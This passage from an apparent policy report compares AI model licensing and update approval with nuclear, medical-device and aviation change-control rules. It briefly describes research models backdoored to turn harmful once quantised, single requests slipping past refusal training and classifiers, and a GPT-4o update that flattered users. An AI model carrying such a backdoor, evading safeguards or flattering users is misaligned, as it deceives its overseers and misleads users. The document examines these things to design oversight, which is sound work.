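Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested such a mixture as a sensible intermediate step, while warning that it would keep some of the drawbacks of a model-based trigger. The bill settles one of their questions by including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. But the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could only raise the thresholds, and so could not lower the compute threshold to include another small model that turned out to be unexpectedly capable.

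Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without registering. This requirement resembles a licence but is much weaker, because the registration provisions contain no safety test. To register, the company supplies its names, addresses, main owners and contacts and pays a fee.

The bill licenses only the verifiers, private organisations that must show they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier examines the developer's risk framework, governance and monitoring, and judges whether they reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The review covers internal use, so before the Hugging Face attack a verifier could have examined how OpenAI contained its agents. The Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier identified the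 problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

But the bill doesn't require anyone to approve a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected first to the bill's override of state AI laws and then to this lack of required approval. Its president, Brad Carson, argued in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that developers with a strong incentive to release risky models would be weighing the costs and benefits themselves. He also expected the market for verifiers to take years to set up. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early. As introduced, the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

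The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to House committees on 23 July. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), cites a Politico report that the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would also let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by 29 November.

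President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 selects models by their cyber abilities rather than their training compute. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it directs the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring these abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government early access for up to 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) says this period comes before developers release the model to other trusted partners, and that a May draft had allowed 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

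Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline the review and release the model anyway. It also covers only cyber abilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology without reaching the threshold. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) regards the benchmarks and the review period as significant institutional machinery. The American AI Security Act would require a similar 30-day review by the NSA.

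China places its requirements on services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this has worked much like a deployment licence, because companies have generally waited for the regulator to accept the filing before launching to the public.

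The Chinese rules are less clear about updates. The 2022 algorithm regulations, which govern the filing, give a provider ten working days to amend it when the filed information changes, but do not specify whether retraining the model behind an existing service requires a new filing. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements that include repeating the provider's own security assessment after an important update, which leaves the provider to judge what counts as important. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train and internally test a model for months before these rules applied.

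## Deciding which changes need a new approval

Chinese providers decide for themselves which updates are important enough to assess again. American reactor operators also make the first judgement about their own changes, but an NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out in detail how to make it. An AI authority would probably want to copy this rule before any other part of reactor licensing, because it lets a licensed plant keep changing without a new review each time.

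### How an operator screens its own changes

The operator first decides whether an addition, removal or modification counts as a change under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule. It counts only if it affects a function in the plant's design, the way staff carry out or control that function, or an analysis showing that the plant will work as intended. The commission's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), written for its inspectors, calls this step screening. Editorial changes and changes with only beneficial effects don't need a full evaluation. If the operator can't conclude that a change has no adverse effect, it must carry out a full evaluation.

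The operator must consider a change's effects even when the safety analysis report doesn't name the part being changed, because the change can affect equipment elsewhere in the plant. In its 1999 revision of the rule, the NRC gave the example of a pump's bearings. The report may not mention the bearings, but it describes what the pump has to do, so the operator must check whether new bearings affect that. Ordinary maintenance is exempt as long as the plant returns to the same configuration afterwards.

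The operator then checks the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. Any change to those needs a licence amendment, which only the NRC can grant. If the specifications stay the same, the operator applies eight criteria, and it needs an amendment if the change meets any of them. The table lists each criterion beside the nearest question for an AI model.

| A reactor change needs approval if it would… | Nearest question for an AI model |
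|---|---|
| Make an accident already analysed more than minimally more frequent | Will a known kind of harmful incident happen more often? |
| Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | Will a safeguard fail more often? |
| More than minimally increase the radiological consequences of an analysed accident | Will a known kind of incident do more harm? |
| More than minimally increase the radiological consequences of an analysed malfunction | Will the failure of a safeguard do more harm? |
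| Make a different type of accident possible | Could the model now cause a kind of harm that nobody assessed? |
| Make possible a malfunction with a different result | Could a safeguard now fail with effects that nobody assessed? |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Does the model still meet fixed limits in its safety tests? |
| Depart from the method used in the safety analysis | Has the developer changed the tests? |

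A benefit under one criterion can't make up for a harm under another. The operator must also evaluate changes separately unless they depend on each other to work. This prevents it from avoiding review by pairing a change that reduces safety with one that adds it.

What counts as "minimal" is mostly a matter of judgement, but the inspectors' guidance gives a formula for radiation doses. A change may raise the dose the operator calculates for an accident by up to a tenth of the gap between the current figure and the legal limit. If the limit were 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the current figure 15, the operator could go up to 16 without approval. The new figure must also stay within the NRC's review guideline for that accident, if there is one.

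When an operator evaluates a change and makes it without approval, it has to write down why the change didn't need an amendment. Another reviewer should be able to follow the reasoning without asking the person who wrote it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't accept a checklist. The operator keeps its records of plant changes until the licence ends, and at least every 24 months it sends the NRC a brief description of each change with a summary of the evaluation. These reports leave out the changes that the operator screened out at the start, so inspectors have to check those for mistakes separately.

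### The 1999 revision and Part 53

Before 1999, a change needed NRC approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read strictly, this covered even the smallest increase, and the NRC concluded that it had burdened the industry heavily "with no clear safety benefits". The NRC changed the wording to "more than a minimal increase". It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", because people confused whether a change was safe with whether it needed approval, and replaced a test about reducing the "margin of safety" with the criteria on barriers and methods.

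The NRC could tolerate small increases because the original licences had never been based on precise accident frequencies. Reviewers had used cautious assumptions and sorted accidents into rough classes, such as those likely to happen more than once and those unlikely to happen during the plant's life. Under the revision, operators also need not count an increase in probability when the uncertainty is too large for anyone to reasonably conclude that there was one.

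The test in Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing framework, relies more on calculated risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, the operator analyses event sequences, each running from an initial fault through later failures to an outcome. It needs approval if a change makes a sequence significant to the plant's risk for the first time, pushes one past its limits, or raises an overall measure of risk above its target. A change that introduces a new accident into the design analysis also needs approval. The rule still uses the word "minimal" to limit increases in the consequences of accidents in that analysis and any weakening of defence in depth, the practice of having several layers of protection.

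The Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* sets a different test for the operator's management programmes under Part 53. An operator may revise its quality-assurance programme without approval if the revision doesn't reduce the commitments the NRC accepted. It must apply to reduce a commitment, but the reduction counts as accepted if the NRC hasn't replied after 60 days. The operator may also revise its emergency plan without approval if the revision doesn't make the plan less effective, but it must report the revision within 30 days.

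### Applying the criteria to an AI model

Six of the eight criteria in 50.59 compare the change with accidents and malfunctions that the safety analysis report already covers. AI developers have no agreed list of that kind. They test for broad dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but these categories are much vaguer than an analysed accident, which is defined by its starting fault, the equipment that responds and the resulting dose. No one has good figures for how often each kind of harm happens now, partly because people who misuse a model successfully have good reason to hide it.

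The NRC started with rough classes, which worked for reactors because engineers largely agreed on which failures to assume and could calculate what would follow. An AI authority could also start with rough classes, but it would first have to write the list of accidents, and developers would keep finding that their models could do things the list didn't account for.

The last two criteria transfer more easily. The barrier criterion doesn't allow a change to exceed the limit, even minimally. An AI authority could set similar limits, such as a cap on the share of harmful requests from a fixed test set that get past the safeguards. Such a limit would be easy to check, but it would protect the public only to the extent that the test requests resembled real attacks.

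The NRC added the criterion on methods partly because an operator might switch to a more lenient analysis and later use it to argue that a physical change needed no approval. An AI developer could do the same by replacing a hard test with an easy one. Under the reactor rule, an operator may use a new method without approval if its results are more cautious or essentially the same, or if the NRC has already approved it for that purpose. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could adopt a test that found more dangerous ability without approval, but would need approval for one that found less.

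An authority could also use the programme test in Part 53 and ask whether an update weakens one of the developer's commitments, such as monitoring for certain kinds of misuse. It could answer that without predicting an accident. However, a developer could keep every commitment while training a much more dangerous model, so this test couldn't replace the others.

The reporting interval would also need to be much shorter than 24 months, because a new AI model takes the lead about every seven weeks.

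### Four changes put through the test

A developer might rewrite its system prompt so that a chatbot handles conversations about suicide better, as Anthropic did for claude.ai. A reactor operator could screen a change out of further review if it had only beneficial effects. The AI developer can test the conversations it meant to improve, but the prompt also applies to every other conversation, including those about medicines or explosives. If it tested a thousand of those and found no difference, it would still be guessing whether a thousand was enough, because nobody knows which requests the new wording affects.

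A reinforcement-learning refresh changes the weights, so the developer couldn't reasonably screen it out. If the refresh was meant to improve programming, the model may also have become better at exploiting software flaws. Tests can measure that gain, but the developer would have to guess the resulting frequency of cyberattacks, which depends on how many attackers use the model, what they could do without it and how often the safeguards stop them. The developer would also have to guess about abilities it hadn't thought to test.

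Quantisation resembles replacing a reactor component with an equivalent one, which an operator can do without a full evaluation. Quantised models often score nearly as well as the originals on standard tests. But in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision and harmfully once someone quantised them. Their experiment shows that a developer can't assume that test results for the original hold for the quantised copy. It doesn't show how often quantisation does damage by accident, because they designed the models to behave this way. To call the two equivalent, a developer has to choose which behaviours must match and how closely, and there is no agreed standard for either.

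New tool access is the clearest case. Connecting a chatbot to an email account would need approval, because the chatbot could then send fraudulent emails, a type of accident that wasn't possible before. But almost any tool makes something new possible, so it is hard to decide which ones shouldn't need approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this by disregarding accidents that would require several independent failures. An AI developer can't easily tell whether failures are independent, because one cleverly worded request might get past both the model's refusal training and the classifier meant to back it up.

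All four changes would probably go to full evaluation, because the developer couldn't rule out an adverse effect. But the reactor rule then resolves doubt in the operator's favour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants some reason to think that a malfunction has become more likely, and doesn't make the operator prove that it hasn't. This is sensible for a pump that engineers understand well. For AI, the same rule would let the prompt edit and the quantised copy go ahead without a new approval, along with any refresh that showed no measured gain in a dangerous skill, mainly because so little is known about their effects. An authority could instead make developers prove that risk hadn't increased, but then nearly every update would need approval.

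### "Substantial modification" in AI laws

AI laws mostly use the test of whether a modification is substantial, without reference to accident frequencies. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way, releasing its weights and adding a feature.

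Ordinary retraining doesn't fit this definition well. Suppose a developer improved a model through months of reinforcement learning and served it under the same name with the same features. The way the developer deployed the model wouldn't have changed, even if the model had become much better at finding software flaws. Yet giving the older, weaker model a new feature might count as a change.

The same bill's instructions for counting training compute suggest a broader meaning. They refer to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", as if the first two were examples of the third. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shortens this to "any subsequent substantial modification". A developer could also treat a heavily retrained model as new, which would trigger the same duty to publish a report. But the bill doesn't define "new"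 either.

The bill leaves these questions to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria for substantial modifications. The criteria would have to fit the definition in the statute, so a developer could challenge any that covered retraining with no change in deployment. Large developers would also have to publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Congress could avoid a challenge to the criteria by adding changes in capability to the definition while Trahan is rewriting the bill.

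The ambiguity matters less because the developer only has to publish its report by the time it deploys the modified model. A developer that wrongly skipped the report could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a similar phrase would determine whether an update has to go through the NSA's review, according to MeriTalk. Developers would have a much stronger reason to describe their updates as minor.

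California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to report. Each can therefore set its own threshold, though the public can see it. New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 to largely follow California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and probably raises the same question of which modifications count. Saxena reports that Trahan's office has said the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law.

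The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the reactor approach. It requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Retraining can therefore count even if the product looks the same to users.

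But the definition has no equivalent of "more than minimal". A small loss of accuracy might or might not "affect" compliance, and the provider judges that first. The definition applies to AI systems built for particular uses, such as screening job applicants. For the general-purpose models these systems are built on, the Commission instead uses its broad idea of a single model lifecycle.

### When small changes add up

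An operator using 50.59 must judge each change against the plant as it stands after all the earlier ones. This keeps the comparison accurate, but the plant can gradually move away from what the NRC approved. In the dose example, a change that took the figure from 15 to 16 rem would leave a gap of 9 rem, so the next change could add another 0.9 rem. Ten such changes would use up about 65% of the original gap without any approval, unless the NRC's review guideline stopped them sooner.

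An aviation authority approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes the design can ask to amend the certificate instead of applying for a new one. Under the changed-product rule of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency considers the change together with earlier relevant design changes. If the combined change is significant, the affected parts of the aircraft must generally meet current safety standards. Unaffected parts can remain under older standards, and the FAA can make exceptions where meeting the current ones would be impractical or add little to safety.

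Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the fourth generation of an aircraft the FAA had first certified 50 years earlier. The FAA treated the MAX as a significant change and reviewed it for about five years. It had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

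Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, and to respond only when two kinds of sensor reading agreed. In 2016 the company extended it to low-speed flight, let it move the tail stabiliser about four times as far, and allowed it to act on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, which crashed, killing 346 people.

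A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents hadn't presented MCAS as one complete function. It recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers hadn't known about the 2016 revision, although some of the agency's flight-test staff had. A House committee found that Boeing employees had preferred in 2013 to describe MCAS as an extension of an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training.

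In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and to explain how it can fail. The act also directs the FAA to revise the process for amended certificates so that reviewers consider the whole aircraft.

The changed-product rule required the FAA to consider earlier changes together, but that didn't help engineers who had an out-of-date description of one of the systems. An AI law that only required developers to consider the cumulative effect of their updates could fail the same way. Developers would also have Boeing's incentive to describe a new function as an extension of an old one, especially if they screened their own changes.

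AI developers have already seen harmless-looking changes combine badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said in May that the update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, that had each looked beneficial alone but might have caused the problem together. An authority that evaluated each change separately, as the reactor rule usually requires, could have approved all of them.

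A developer can guard against drift in a way that an aircraft maker can't, by keeping the model file that the authority approved and running the same tests on it and the current version. The comparison would measure change since the approval, not just since the last update. Automated tests are quick enough to repeat for each update, but expert red-teaming takes longer and would have to happen at intervals.

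Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods, had increased fourfold, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. A licensing authority could also use accumulated change to decide when a model needs a new approval, even if no single update seemed important, though six months would now be rather long.

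### When trivial changes need approval

The builders of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia had the opposite problem. In February 2012 the NRC gave each unit a combined licence that incorporated a certified standard design. The builders needed approval to change some parts of that design, even when the change didn't affect safety. By the time the units were running, the NRC had amended each licence more than 150 times.

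One early amendment concerned the steel reinforcing bars in Unit 3's foundation, after inspectors found that they did not match the certified design. The company applied to change the licence and didn't pour the main foundation until March 2013, after the NRC had agreed. The agency also set up a procedure that let the builders continue at their own risk while it considered an amendment. The project's long delays had many other causes too, including the 2017 bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the reactor's designer. But amendments took up time that engineers and reviewers could have spent on changes that mattered more.

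More than 150 amendments in about 11 years is roughly 14 a year for each unit. A frontier developer could easily make 14 changes to its prompts, classifiers and weights in a month, so an authority that reviewed each one would fall behind almost immediately. Reviewing every change would also delay repairs. Anthropic altered one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch, and if such changes had to wait for approval, a faulty safeguard could stay in place for weeks.

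An authority could reduce the number of applications by letting developers strengthen safeguards immediately and report the change afterwards. It could require prior approval only when a developer weakens safeguards, adds new kinds of tool access, releases the weights, or makes a change that moves test results too far from those of the approved version. It could also agree to some changes in advance. Developers would still misjudge some updates, and some "strengthened" safeguards would prove weaker, so the authority would have to inspect a sample of the changes made without an application, including those that developers had decided they did not need to report.

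## Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration lets some makers of AI medical devices change their products without asking for approval each time. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them, and asks the FDA to approve the list along with the device. A reactor operator using 10 CFR 50.59, by contrast, applies the same general criteria to any change it wants to make.

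The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. It proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The agency published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and a new edition under the same title (2025) in August 2025. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, but the FDA must authorise a plan before they can use it.

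### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, a manufacturer might retrain the software on new data to make it more accurate, or make it work with another brand of scanner. The device must keep the same intended use.

The second part, the protocol for making and testing the changes, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and tell users about the update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so a series of small losses in performance can't go unnoticed. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that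 version. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another and what they would do together. It might catch a case like OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, whose parts had each looked beneficial alone.

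If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it. Even a change listed in the plan will probably need a new application if the manufacturer tests it differently than planned. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, so it would have to apply again.

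### An update to a lung-disease device

IMVARIA makes Fibresolve, software that reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from about 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised Fibresolve and its change plan in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. IMVARIA employs some of the authors.

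Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If the lung measurement is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

The update's sensitivity, the share of IPF patients it identifies, had to be above 30%, and its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly rules out, had to be above 80%. The company also had to show that neither figure had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points from version 1.

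Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Version 1 identified 34 of the 83 and correctly ruled out IPF in 188 of the other 217. Version 2 identified 37 and correctly ruled out 191. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1). The interval excludes a loss of 10 points, so the update passed, although the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

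The plan allowed IMVARIA to add an entire neural network without a new application, because the software still did the same job and the company could measure it the same way. The plan's limits were not very demanding, since version 2 met them despite missing 46 of the 83 IPF patients. That many misses may be tolerable in a device that doctors use alongside other evidence.

### How many devices have plans

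By June 2026, US regulators had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after approval. Few of these devices have change plans, though estimates vary. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices for 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The consultancy Innolitics counted 12 among 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

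These counts are inconsistent. A review of radiology devices, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 22 with plans cleared in 2025. With the 28 from 2024, that makes 50, already more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The FDA's records may partly explain the discrepancy, since the same review found that the agency's database didn't match its summaries of individual devices for 9 of 34 devices.

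Most of the planned changes in radiology involved retraining on new data, working with more equipment or optimising the algorithm. The public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring, or how far performance could drift before the manufacturer had to retrain the model. Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity but could not identify the reason for it. These counts do not show how often manufacturers have used their plans or whether patients benefited. The Fibresolve study provides direct evidence about one update, but it is small and comes partly from the manufacturer.

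### The exception in the EU AI Act

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation.

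The EU AI Act's explanatory text (*Recital 128*) describes systems that adapt automatically while in use. A company that retrains its model every month and releases each new version manually doesn't clearly fit that description. It probably wouldn't need a new assessment anyway, because the Act's definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment.

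The Act is much less specific than the FDA's guidance. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it doesn't say how precisely a provider must define the range of future changes, so a provider could describe the range loosely. For many high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews every plan. Article 43(4) doesn't cover general-purpose models, which need no such assessment before release.

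### Why general-purpose models are harder

A device such as Fibresolve has one intended use, and its manufacturer can count its mistakes, but a general-purpose model has many uses and no single error rate.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. After a planned round of retraining, the monitor can also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the manufacturer must submit a new application. That rule suits a device that hospitals buy for a stated purpose. But people can use a chatbot's new ability whether or not the developer advertises it, and the developer may not know about it.

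In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency acknowledged that such devices might have too many possible inputs and outputs for its usual testing to be practical, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The paper invited comments until 19 October and did not propose a policy. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device by April 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

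The discussion paper raises the possibility of companies submitting a file about an underlying model for device makers to cite. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). So the agency with the most experience of change plans still thinks in terms of particular uses.

The statistics also apply poorly to misuse. The Fibresolve result is useful if future patients resemble the 300 in the test. But people who want to misuse a model look for the requests its safeguards handle worst, so a low failure rate on a random sample may be a poor predictor of how often they succeed.

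AI developers also have different incentives from device manufacturers. A manufacturer has to show that its device works well enough, so careless testing usually counts against it. An AI developer working within a limit on dangerous abilities would have to show that its model stays below that limit, and careless testing would help it pass. The authority would have to specify the tools, computation and expert effort for each test, or run the tests itself.

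Developers also often use one language model to grade another's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating such graders, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation whenever a manufacturer has used a grader to choose an update. A licence for general-purpose models would need a similar check, perhaps with people grading a sample of the answers, because a change in the grader could look like a change in the model.

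### When developers retest their own models

AI developers have faced a similar problem in their voluntary safety frameworks, where they had to decide how much a model could change before they repeated their tests for dangerous abilities. The early frameworks used fixed triggers, mostly based on effective compute.

| Developer | Early trigger for new tests | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months (2023) | Fourfold increase, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements (2024) |
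| OpenAI | More than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | No fixed figure; includes updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular testing, with no fixed figure (2025) |

Anthropic's 2023 policy also included a safety margin. The company planned to set its warning level so that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that passed one test should not have become dangerous before the next.

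The developers later loosened or dropped most of these figures. Anthropic explained in 2024 that testing every three months had led its staff to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. That is a reasonable case for testing less often, though models were also improving faster by then. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy again and withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A developer can revise a voluntary trigger whenever it becomes inconvenient, but a licence holder would need the authority's agreement to change one.

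Even a binding compute trigger would have the same weakness as a compute threshold, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model with little extra computation. An authority would need to limit measured abilities as well as computation and time.

### A sample clause

Some updates could still qualify for advance approval. A developer could strengthen a classifier, provided the new version did not let through requests that the old one blocked. The developer could also fix faults in the surrounding software if the fix gave the model no new abilities, and retrain the model if its dangerous abilities stayed within stated limits. The plan would not cover new tools, weaker safeguards or the release of the weights.

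A clause in a licence might read as follows. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

1. The developer may release an update without further approval if the update strengthens a safeguard, corrects a software fault or retrains the approved model. The update must not add a tool, a permission or a new kind of input.
2. Before release, an independent laboratory runs the authority's secret tests on the update and on the approved version. For an urgent safeguard repair, the laboratory may run them up to 48 hours after release.
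3. No more than 20 of 2,000 harmful test requests may get past the updated safeguards.
4. With its safeguards off, the updated model may solve at most 10 more tasks than the approved version on each set of 200 tasks that test a dangerous skill.
5. If an update fails, the developer must withhold or withdraw it. The laboratory may repeat the test only if the test itself was faulty.
6. This permission ends after 90 days, or once further training has used 5% as much computation as all training before approval, whichever comes first. The developer must then obtain a full evaluation.

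The fourth limit applies to the total change since the approved version, so ten successive updates can't each add ten tasks. The reactor rule on radiation doses is looser, because each change may use up a tenth of whatever gap remains below the dose limit.

The fifth paragraph's ban on repeat tests matters because test results vary by chance. Suppose a safeguard really lets through 1.2% of harmful requests of the kind in the test, which is above the 1% limit. It would still pass about a quarter of the time. If the developer could submit five such versions, each tested on fresh requests, the chance that at least one would pass is roughly 75%. The ban would also have to cover near-identical versions, and the authority would have to decide what counts as near-identical.

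A bigger gap in the clause is that its tests cover only the dangerous skills someone thought to include. A retrained model that had learned a different one would meet every limit. The full evaluation after 90 days would give experts a chance to find that skill, but people could have been using the model for nearly all of that time.

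## Handling changes made by other parties

An airline that wants more efficient wingtips on its older aircraft can buy them from a company other than the aircraft's manufacturer. That company designs the part and applies to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, for a supplemental type certificate. This process lets outsiders change a certified design, but the FAA still reviews the change. The change plans for medical devices offer nothing similar, because they cover only the manufacturer's own updates.

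Under *Supplemental Type Certificates* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a company that doesn't hold an aircraft's type certificate must apply for a supplemental one to make a major change to the design. The manufacturer that holds the certificate can either do the same or amend the original. The most extensive redesigns need a new type certificate.

The applicant must show that the altered aircraft meets the requirements that apply to it, including the rules on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency if the change affects those. A wingtip maker therefore has to work out how its part affects the rest of the aircraft. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) suggest in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that regulators could evaluate a modified AI model in the same way, by checking that the whole model is still safe to use.

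The company that holds the supplemental certificate is responsible for the modification. It has to report serious failures to the FAA, supply maintenance instructions, and give written permission to anyone who uses the certificate to alter an aircraft. The original manufacturer generally doesn't have to share its design data with an outside applicant, who can buy the data or measure and test the aircraft instead. One aircraft may carry several of these modifications, and under the certificates the installer usually has to check that a new one is compatible with those already there.

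This arrangement can go wrong when the modifier doesn't understand what the original design relied on. In September 1998, Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11, caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Contractors had fitted an entertainment system under a supplemental type certificate. Canada's Transportation Safety Board reported in 2003 that one of the system's wires had arced near where the fire probably began, though it couldn't tell whether that arc came first. The contractors had also connected the system so that it stayed on when the pilots used the switch meant to cut power to the cabin. The board found no link between that connection and the fire, but the system had been certified even though it didn't fit the MD-11's emergency procedures.

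### Why the aviation method doesn't transfer

An airline can't easily hide an altered aircraft, and it can't legally fly one with an unapproved major change. But someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it without asking anyone and publish the result under a pseudonym.

The numbers are also much larger. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of other models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. These figures are old. They also don't count modifiers exactly, since one person can upload many models and many Azure customers may never have fine-tuned anything. But if an authority spent one working day on each of 900,000 models, it would need about 4,000 reviewers for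 a year.

Fine-tuning an AI model for one task can alter its behaviour on unrelated tasks, whereas a new seat cover on an aircraft doesn't affect the landing gear. An authority therefore can't safely ignore a modification just because it has a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about tax or writing in a company's style.

### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

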